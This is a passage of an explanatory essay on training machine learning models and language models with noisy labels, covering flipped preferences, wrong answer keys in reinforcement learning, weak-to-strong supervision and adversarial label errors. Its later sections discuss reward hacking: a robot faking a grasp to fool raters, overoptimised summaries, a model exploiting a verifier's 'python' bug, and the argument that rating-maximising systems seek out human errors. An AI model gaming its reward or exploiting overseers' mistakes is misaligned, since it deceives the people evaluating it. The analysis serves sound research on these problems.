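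Human checking is the best treatment in the table, but it costs money. Suppose the budget pays for 2,000 careful labels in the dataset with 20% noise. Checking random photos would correct about 400 mistakes and raise the value from 3,600 to 4,624, while checking the flagged photos would raise it to 8,464. But removing the flagged photos and paying the same people to label 2,000 new ones would also raise it to 8,464.

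Under this rule, therefore, checking flagged examples has no advantage over buying new labels. In practice, checking rescues rare examples that a new random sample might not contain. If the budget covers only some of the checks, it should go to uncertain examples and those from small classes. A program can relabel the near-certain errors and leave the labels that are probably correct.

A team needs test labels that don't share the training labels' mistakes to tell which treatment worked. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* replaced the original test labels with experts' corrections, and GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and it dropped from second to eighth. The procedure may have favoured GPT-4, because experts rechecked only the labels that a group of models including GPT-4 had disputed.

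It makes sense to use the first careful labels for the test set. With 400 of them, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect the gains of 10 points or more that Li and colleagues found after heavy memorisation, but not the fraction of a point that a filter might add to accuracy on a dataset with 3% noise.

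## Language models trained on wrong preferences and wrong answer keys

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model writes text, so its training data need other kinds of label. After a model has learned to predict a large body of text, developers usually train it further on three kinds:

- A demonstration is a prompt with a response to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning makes that response more probable, using the loss −log p(response).
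- A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a record of which one an annotator preferred.
- A reference answer is the official solution to a problem. The model writes its own attempts, and a program rewards those that match.

A demonstration can contain a mistake, an annotator can pick the worse response, and an answer key can list the wrong number.

### What flipped preferences do

One way to use preferences is to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. Its loss on a pair is

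−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces each score with

β × log(p(response)/p₀(response)),

where p is the response's probability under the model being trained and p₀ its probability before DPO. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

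Let m be the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other response. The loss −log σ(m) is the cross-entropy for two classes, so randomly flipped preferences are symmetric label noise, with a threshold at a 50% flip rate. As in classifiers, once the model has learned which response is better, each flipped pair produces a larger gradient on m than each correct pair, so the model gradually memorises the flips.

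In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), Kong, Xu and colleagues flipped the preference labels on some of the 12,066 training pairs in Golden HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies. The table shows what they call reward accuracy for Llama2-7B. For reward models, this is how often the better response in a test pair gets the higher score, but for DPO it is a win rate against the preferred test responses, so the last two rows are not directly comparable with the others.

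| Method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| cDPO (softened loss) | 96.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| rDPO (corrected loss) | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Reward model | 96.6% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| PerpCorrect, then reward model | 96.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

By the squared rule, 12,066 pairs with 40% flipped carry only about as much information as 480 clean ones. But rDPO scored 90.5% when trained on the 12,066 pairs, so most of DPO's drop in score came from fitting the flipped pairs, not from a lack of information.

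### Robust losses, flipping and filtering

cDPO and rDPO leave every pair in place and change the loss. If L(m) = −log σ(m) and ε is the estimated share of flipped pairs, the new losses are

- cDPO: (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)
- rDPO: [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The cDPO loss is lowest when σ(m), the probability the model gives the recorded preference, equals 1 − ε. With ε at 20%, training raises this probability up to 80% and lowers it if it goes higher, which limits memorisation. The rDPO loss uses Natarajan and colleagues' correction with equal flip rates, so its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean pairs.

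*PORT* (2026) describes ROPO as another robust loss that adjusts the strength of its correction to the estimated noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested these losses with label flips that depended on the example. Ordinary DPO and a variant called SimPO lost accuracy fastest, while ROPO, cDPO and rDPO were moderately resilient. The paper's method, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, did best.

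PerpCorrect, the method of Kong and colleagues, finds the flipped pairs and flips them back. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the words or word pieces in a text. Text that a model finds likely has a low perplexity. For each pair, the method computes

log(perplexity of chosen response) − log(perplexity of rejected response).

If the chosen response has a perplexity of 12 and the rejected one 6, the difference is 0.69, which suggests a flipped label. In detail:

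1. Train a copy of the model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs. Before this step, the differences for correct and flipped pairs overlap completely.
2. Compute the difference for every noisy pair and fit two bell curves, one for correct pairs and one for flipped pairs.
3. Train the copy again, adding the pairs with the lowest differences as they are and those with the highest differences after flipping them. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to separate the curves further.
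4. Flip every pair above the point where the curves cross, then train the final model.

Flipping suits preference data because each pair has only two possible labels. By the earlier rule for two classes, when 40% of all pairs are mislabeled, flipping a few flagged pairs is better than removing them if more than 55% of the flagged pairs are mislabeled.

On OASST1, a harder dataset of assistant conversations, the robust losses did not help much. With 40% of the pairs flipped, phi-2, a smaller model, scored 52.4% with DPO, 49.2% with cDPO, 45.2% with rDPO and 68.5% with PerpCorrect. Correction adds little if a robust loss already works well. On Golden HH, adding correction raised rDPO's score by 5.3 points at 40% noise but lowered it by 0.7 points at 10% noise.

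PerpCorrect's score depends heavily on the number of clean pairs. At 40% noise on Golden HH, it scored 81.4% with ten clean pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. Kong and colleagues compared it with DPO, cDPO and rDPO, but not with a model trained only on the clean pairs, so we can't tell how much the noisy data added. They also flipped pairs at random, and random errors are easier to find than errors caused by an annotator's consistent preference for, say, longer answers.

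Other methods remove suspect preference pairs instead. Filtered DPO scores each pair with an existing reward model and drops it if the chosen response doesn't outscore the rejected one by a large enough margin. *PORT* argues that the reward model can itself be wrong, and that dropping a pair discards the whole text even if only a few words are at fault. Pairs can also be filtered by confidence. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports that training on only the preference labels a small model was most confident in worked better than training on all the human labels.

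In some pairs, the two responses are about equally good, so flipping the label replaces one arbitrary preference with another. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore treats each pair as correct, flipped or tied, depending on how the model's own preference has developed during training. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the method's responses beat those of DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

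### Using feedback to repair demonstrations

Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then collect comparisons between responses for preference training. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, asked whether the comparisons would be more useful for correcting the demonstrations. In most of their experiments, a small language model served as the unreliable annotator, which wrote demonstrations for a larger model and compared pairs of responses. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe replies to instructions.

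After fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than its demonstrations but much less accurate than the same model trained on correct demonstrations. DPO with the unreliable comparisons then brought little or no improvement. A small β, which worked well with perfect comparisons, let the model change a lot and learn the judge's mistakes. A large β prevented this but also kept the model close to the fine-tuned version, so the errors it had learned from the demonstrations remained.

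Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons differently:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the other half.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new response with the current demonstration.
4. Where the new response wins, replace the demonstration. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
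5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the updated dataset, then repeat.

Step 2 produces out-of-sample predictions, which are the usual way to guard against memorisation. Step 5 starts over, which allows large changes without training more and more on the judge's errors.

The comparisons matter because the new responses are not always better. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, only the new response is correct for 100 and only the demonstration is correct for 150. Replacing every demonstration would cause a net loss of 50 correct answers. A judge that picks the correct response 70% of the time would accept 70 of the 100 improvements and 45 of the 150 harmful changes, a net gain of 25. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without using a judge.

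Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to make each comparison. One person who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method that combines decision trees, described an unmapped forest. Another participant replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did over two rounds.

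When both the demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, however, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary. Ye and colleagues also did not test PPO with a separate reward model, which held up well against flipped pairs in Kong and colleagues' experiments.

### Wrong answers in the key

In mathematics and coding, a program can check the model's work, so training needs no annotator to compare responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each problem. A verifier gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then computes for each attempt

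(reward − average reward for the problem) / (standard deviation of those rewards).

This number is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 14 but the answer key has 12, and two of the model's eight attempts end in 12. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two attempts get an advantage of 1.73. The other six get −0.58, even if they reached 14. But if no attempt ends in 12, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer in the key active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. A classifier has no equivalent of an inactive label, because every wrong label contributes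 to its loss.

### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model could improve greatly with rewards that contained no correct information. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. An answer key containing only supposedly wrong answers raised it by about 24 points.

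Zhu and Kang (2026) checked that answer key in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Shao and colleagues had built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that did not match the official ones. Of the first 20 answers Zhu and Kang examined, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the official key listed only one. In others, the checking program had not recognised the official answer in a different format.

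They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to compare the "wrong" answers with that list. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements by GPT-5, so its error rate is probably below 3%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with the remaining wrong answers than when trained with clean ones. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Using random numbers as reference answers did even more harm, lowering the model's scores by 6.7 to 27.8 points from their level before training.

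Shao and colleagues' model had scored within 5 points of a model trained on clean data on MATH-500. Removing the correct answers roughly doubled that gap, although the runs come from two papers and other differences in training may have contributed. Smaller amounts of noise also reduced accuracy, by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by steadily more as the noise rate rose.

The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong answer key than from the clean one, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop. The trained model did better than the original with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts when only one had to succeed. Training made it more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

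Zhu and Kang also tested five improved versions of GRPO with half the answers wrong. The changes included dropping problems on which every attempt gets the same reward, limiting the size of updates in other ways, and correcting the rewards using a noise rate that Zhu and Kang supplied. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean answers.

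Human errors did similar damage. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should return the answer. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. On a test set with corrected queries, five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues had used BIRD's original queries as ground truth, so their SQL results are less reliable than their results on school mathematics.

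### Why uninformative rewards can still help

These results refute the claim that wrong answers are nearly harmless, but not the observation that uninformative rewards can raise a score. Researchers disagree about why they do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that Qwen2.5's training data already included some of the benchmark problems, and that training with spurious rewards, such as random or incorrect ones, triggers recall of the memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to clipping, the limit these algorithms place on each update. With random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

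Memorised test answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the language model OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, the word pieces that such models read, with rewards decided by coin tosses. With an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real, held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction probably prompts a method the model already knows, and some of the random updates then reinforce it. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence that an answer key is correct.

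How much noise a model tolerates also depends on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as with none replaced. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Llama models got worse with 50% replaced, as did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in their pretraining data. Llama models learned to give the wrong answers almost as quickly as the correct ones, often with reasoning that did not support the final answer.

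Rahman and colleagues made a Llama model more robust to wrong answers by training it further before reinforcement learning. With 70% of the answers wrong, reinforcement learning improved the model substantially only if they had first pretrained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. It improved most if they had then also fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning.

### A threshold for noisy rewards

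A verifier can also make mistakes when the key is correct, for example if its tests miss a bug in a program. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how much error of this kind training can absorb. Their measure is

J = (share of correct solutions accepted) − (share of wrong solutions accepted).

A correct solution earns J more reward on average than a wrong one. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. This is the same quantity as 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ in the corrected loss for classifiers. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation s, and in a simplified model the probability p of writing a wrong solution then changes at the rate

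−η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η depends on the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, nothing pushes p in either direction, and if J is negative, wrong solutions take over. In this model, noise with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

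In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning lowers the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the Python model scored 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most errors came from rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when most came from accepting wrong ones.

Models also tolerated random errors well in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), corrupting up to 20% of the rewards for coding problems lowered Qwen3 8B's score by less than 1 point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about 2. Those errors affected all the attempts at a problem together. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which flipping the rewards of just 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. They also cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though J was 0.4, a value at which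 the theory predicts only slower learning.

The theory assumes that errors are random for a given level of correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In such a case, J can start out positive and fall as the model learns to trigger the error.

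If we apply the same formula to one problem with a wrong reference answer, the first term of J is zero because the verifier rejects every correct attempt. If a third of the model's wrong attempts match the reference answer, J is −1/3, and training on this problem makes the model worse at it. Yang and colleagues call this kind of wrong answer active. If no attempt matches, J is zero, and they call the answer inactive. The average J over the whole dataset can still be positive, but the model then has to learn to solve this problem from other problems with correct reference answers.

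Correcting the verifier's mistakes can also help. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers to mathematics problems were correct. Correcting such rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Rewriting the key during training

Yang and colleagues found that early in training, a model's accuracy rises about equally fast on problems with correct and wrong reference answers. What the model learns from the first group also helps it solve the second, as in early learning in classifiers. Later, its accuracy on the problems with wrong answers falls behind.

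Their method, Online Label Refinement, replaces suspect answers before that happens. On each pass through the data, it finds the most common final answer among the model's attempts at a problem and records its share of the attempts. After five passes, it replaces the reference answer with the current most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share has been rising. The method fits a straight line to the recorded shares and requires a slope above 0.05 per pass.
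- The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the largest number of passes so far.

Suppose the most common answer to a problem is 14 on all five passes, with shares of 2/8, 3/8, 3/8, 4/8 and 5/8. The slope of these shares is 0.0875 per pass, so 14 replaces the 12 in the key. If either condition fails, the original answer stays.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced answers with strings that the model would almost never generate. For active noise, they used wrong answers from the model's current attempts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8% before training.

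| Wrong answers | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in all ten settings, though the gains varied irregularly between noise rates, which suggests considerable random variation. At 50% noise, inactive answers had the largest gain, from 36.1% to 44.9%, and active ones gained 6.4 points. Refinement also helped with 4,000 problems and 50% noise, by 5.6 points for inactive answers and 3.6 for active ones.

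Replacements that met both conditions were correct more than 90% of the time, and dropping either condition lowered this accuracy by about 20 points. A method that ignores the answer key and always rewards the most common answer scored only 36.9%.

Small-loss selection, which works well for image classifiers, scored only 18.1% here when half the answers were wrong and active, compared with 34.8% for selecting problems at random. In this kind of training, the loss does not show whether the reference answer is right. A small loss often means that all the attempts at a problem got the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from that problem.

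Yang and colleagues' success is consistent with Zhu and Kang's failures, because the five algorithms Zhu and Kang tested left the wrong answers in the key, whereas refinement keeps GRPO and changes the key. Yang and colleagues also found that label smoothing, which leaves the answers in place, did not help with active noise, and that a penalty on confident predictions gained only 1.1 points.

It is less clear whether refinement would work on Zhu and Kang's data. Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from the model itself, and the high rewards it earned suggest that it often preferred them. Where it did, its most common answer would be the wrong one already in the key, so refinement would leave the key unchanged. Yang and colleagues also did not test human errors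 like those in BIRD, where correction by hand is the only repair known to have worked.

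## Wrong labels that follow a pattern: weak supervisors and attackers

Suppose annotators label a third of the cats in a large photo collection "dog". They might slip at random, or they might make the mistake on every indoor photo and on no others. The noise rate is the same, but a model that learns the labels well ends up in very different places:

| | Random slips | Every indoor photo |
|---|---|---|
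| Noise rate among cats | 33% | 33% |
| Cats the model classifies correctly | 100% | 67% |
| Wrong labels that its predictions contradict | All | None |

As with the dark photos of dogs in earlier sections, a filter will not flag the indoor errors, even if it uses out-of-sample predictions.

Patterned errors are also easy for a model to learn. It can fit all of them with one rule, such as "indoor cats are dogs", but must memorize each random error separately.

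A few trusted labels for indoor photos would expose the mistake. The problem is harder when the labels come from a weak supervisor, a person or model less capable than the learner, and nobody has better labels for the same questions.

### Small models as teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started the experiments on this case at OpenAI. They were concerned about future systems whose work people can't judge, such as a program with a million lines of complicated code. As a stand-in for the human, they used a small language model:

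1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it could have achieved.

They report the share of the performance gap recovered,

(student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

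The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They had to answer 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
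| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Student models nearly always outperform their weaker supervisors. Burns and colleagues explain that the large model already learned a lot about the task during pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to the problem that motivated the work.

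The students also copied the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must be repeating wrong answers on at least 15%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Since the student had not yet seen any example twice, it was learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels.

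Stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with correct labels, raised the share recovered on the language questions by 15 percentage points. Stopping when accuracy on the weak labels peaked gave only about a third of that gain, because a student can score well on those labels by copying the weak supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also trained chess models in a chain, where the small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches an even larger one. Using two intermediate models substantially improved the largest students. The chain helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

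### Letting the student overrule its labels

Their most successful method for the language questions adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answer:

(1 − α) × (loss on the weak label) + α × (loss on the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training moves the student's probability down towards 20%. If α is 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%, which equals the student's current probability, so training leaves it unchanged.

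With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. When the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor, training with the extra term did slightly worse than ordinary training.

We would expect this from the arithmetic. The calculation above comes out the same if the supervisor's "no" was correct, and then the term protects the student's mistake. The term acts as a confirmation bias that helps only if the student tends to be right when the two disagree, and nothing in the loss checks whether it is.

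Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. But when they tested supervisors whose errors were easy for the student to predict, in an appendix, the student copied many of those errors.

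Human errors may well be easy for a model to learn. A model pretrained on human writing has seen many examples of people being fooled by confident prose or repeating a popular myth, but it has probably learned little about how a small language model fails. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiment and the real problem. They add that their student models' pretraining data already included human-level work on these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

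### Discarding labels the teacher was unsure of

The confidence term keeps every weak label. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead filters the labels, using information that an ordinary filter does not have. When a language model finishes an answer, its last layer holds a long list of numbers that summarise the question and the answer. These numbers can indicate whether the answer is right, even when right and wrong answers sound equally confident.

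A trust function is a small network that reads this list and estimates the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. To train it, they ran the teacher on questions with known answers and recorded which ones it got right. They then applied the trust function to the teacher's answers on other questions without known answers, kept the answers with the highest scores, and trained the student on those.

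For general knowledge, they trained the function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest student from each of two model families. The OLMo2-1B teacher scored 43.1%, and the Qwen3-0.6B teacher scored 52.6%.

| Labels used to train the student | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Teacher's answers, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
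| Answers the teacher was most confident in | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Answers on which two teachers agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Answers chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

About 98% of the answers that the trust function selected were correct. Across eight students, training on these answers gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on the same number of correct answers in five cases, better in one and worse in two. The results were never more than 0.6 points lower. The teacher's own confidence was much less reliable for selecting answers, and so was agreement between two teachers, which fits the earlier evidence that models share mistakes.

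Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's score before training, whereas Burns and colleagues measure it from the teacher's score, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable. Random answers recovered only 12% of the possible gain for OLMo2-13B by the first measure but 83% by the second, because the student was already far better than its teacher before training.

Selection was harder in mathematics, where only 69% of the selected solutions to one set of competition problems were correct. The teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 4.3% of the test problems. A larger student, Qwen3-4B, improved from 10.9% to 19.6% with randomly chosen solutions, to 22.0% with the trust function and to 22.9% with correct answers, so most of the improvement did not depend on filtering.

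The filter can catch patterned errors because it uses correct labels to learn which internal signs accompany the teacher's mistakes. The limits on methods that use only noisy labels therefore don't apply to it. But the correct labels have to come from a similar task. Its trust function transferred well between sets of multiple-choice questions but poorly when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The function may also miss errors that the teacher makes without any internal sign, such as repeating a falsehood it learned as fact.

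A more basic obstacle is that we can't read a human annotator's internal state this way. We could train a similar filter on observable behavior, such as how long someone took or how often they changed their answer, but the results above come from a much richer signal.

### What rewriting the labels cannot fix

The strong model can also rewrite the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which the strong model is prompted with several questions and the weak model's answers to them, then writes a new answer to a further question. Unlike in the iterative refinement described in the previous section, no judge compares the new answer with the old one.

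Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", or ways of answering. The desired model uses the same concepts in different proportions. Weak answers in the prompt help the strong model infer which concept people want. If it infers the wrong one, the rewritten answers reflect that mistake.

Suppose people want careful answers, which are right 95% of the time, but the strong model can also answer in a careless style, which is right 40% of the time. Given the weak answers, the model infers the careful style with 90% probability. The rewritten answers are right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of the time. Rewriting more answers does not change this accuracy.

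Somerstep and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, neither rewriting weak labels nor training on them directly converges to the desired model, however much data there is. Direct training retains the biases of both the weak labels and the original strong model. A third procedure does converge, by inferring the true proportions of the concepts from the confused answers. This method is idealised, and they say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their test on school mathematics, rewritten labels did worse than high-quality ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning when trained directly on the weak labels.

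Other theories give more favourable results by assuming more about the data. For instance, under the expansion condition of Wei and colleagues, correct neighbours can outweigh the errors. The impossibility result therefore shows only that rewriting has no general guarantee, and weak supervision can still work.

### A dispute over regular human errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make predictable errors, so the best way to predict their ratings is to predict the errors too. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them would seek out the cases where people are wrong. Yudkowsky expects this to be fatal if the system is powerful enough.

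*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue that Zack Davis published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, presents experimental evidence against this view. Its optimist, Simplicia, notes that networks trained on MNIST with twenty noisy labels for every correct one still did well, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance, but the pessimist, Doomimir, leaves the stage before answering.

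Some readers on LessWrong argued that the MNIST results and those of Burns and colleagues are evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. Others replied that the experiments, read closely, support it.

I think the critics are right about MNIST. Rolnick and colleagues never made a wrong label more common than the correct one, and accuracy collapsed when the two were tied. Simplicia's own statement of the result includes the condition that the correct label be the most common. Yudkowsky is concerned with questions that most raters get wrong, and both the experiment and the theory suggest that the network would learn the wrong answer to those.

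A network can learn a regular error without losing accuracy, because accuracy counts only the most probable answer. Suppose many of the 1s, though not most, are labelled 7. If the share is 20%, a well-trained network shown a 1 should give "7" a probability of about 20% and still score full marks. This weakens the optimists' reply that a network that readily learned such errors ought to have lost accuracy steadily as they became more common. The learned error would matter in a language model that draws its answers at random from its probabilities, because it would give the wrong answer one time in five.

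One objection is that this account predicts no loss of accuracy until a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one, whereas accuracy on ImageNet fell well before any wrong label came close. Limited data can explain the early decline, so it is not good evidence for or against the account.

The argument about Burns and colleagues relied on a critic's rough calculation from their graphs. When the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student agrees with about 90% of its correct answers and about 70% of its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, this means that the student alone is wrong on 10% × 60% = 6% of all questions, and both are wrong on 70% × 40% = 28%. The critic attributed all 28 points to copying and concluded that copied errors were already the main limit on the student's performance.

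This overcounts copying, because some questions are hard and a large model trained on correct labels would also get some of them wrong in the same way. Two models of equal size make very similar predictions even when both learn from correct labels.

The fairer comparison is with the large model trained on correct labels. The student in the example scores 66%. If it has recovered 25% of the gap, the median that Burns and colleagues report for their widest gap in size, the large model would score 84% with correct labels. It would then get 16% of the questions wrong, and the weak labels would account for the other 18 of the student's 34 percentage points of error. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with numbers read off a graph. On these figures the critic's conclusion holds, but narrowly. With the confidence term and 80% of the gap recovered, the student would score about 79%,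 and the weak labels would account for only 5 percentage points of its error.

Optimists can also point out that larger students copied their supervisors less. If more capable models simply became better at predicting their supervisors, we would expect them to copy more. The trend is partly due to larger models making fewer mistakes of any kind. It also comes from errors that were hard to predict, so the appendix on easily predicted errors seems to me the most important evidence against extending the trend to human raters.

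Neither experiment tests the second half of Yudkowsky's claim, about maximising. Ratings can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the highest-rated answers. Suppose a model has learned human ratings and we use it to choose among 1,000 possible answers. People rate 990 of them correctly and overrate the other ten, which are bad but look excellent. The ratings are 99% accurate, yet the highest-rated answer may well be one of the ten.

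There are small examples of this. In 2017, researchers used human judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. People liked the summaries more at first, but less as further training raised the scores.

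In the second result, a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented most of the damage, which optimists take as a sign that the problem is manageable. Critics answer that people were also the final judges, so the study could not detect errors that people never notice. This is a strong objection, and it is why experiments with weak model supervisors are useful. They are among the few experiments in which researchers can identify errors that the supervisor misses.

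### Attackers

An attacker can choose the pattern. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), studied the worst case. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise an adversary who knows the learning method supplies any input and label it likes. They proved that no method can guarantee an error below ε if

β ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

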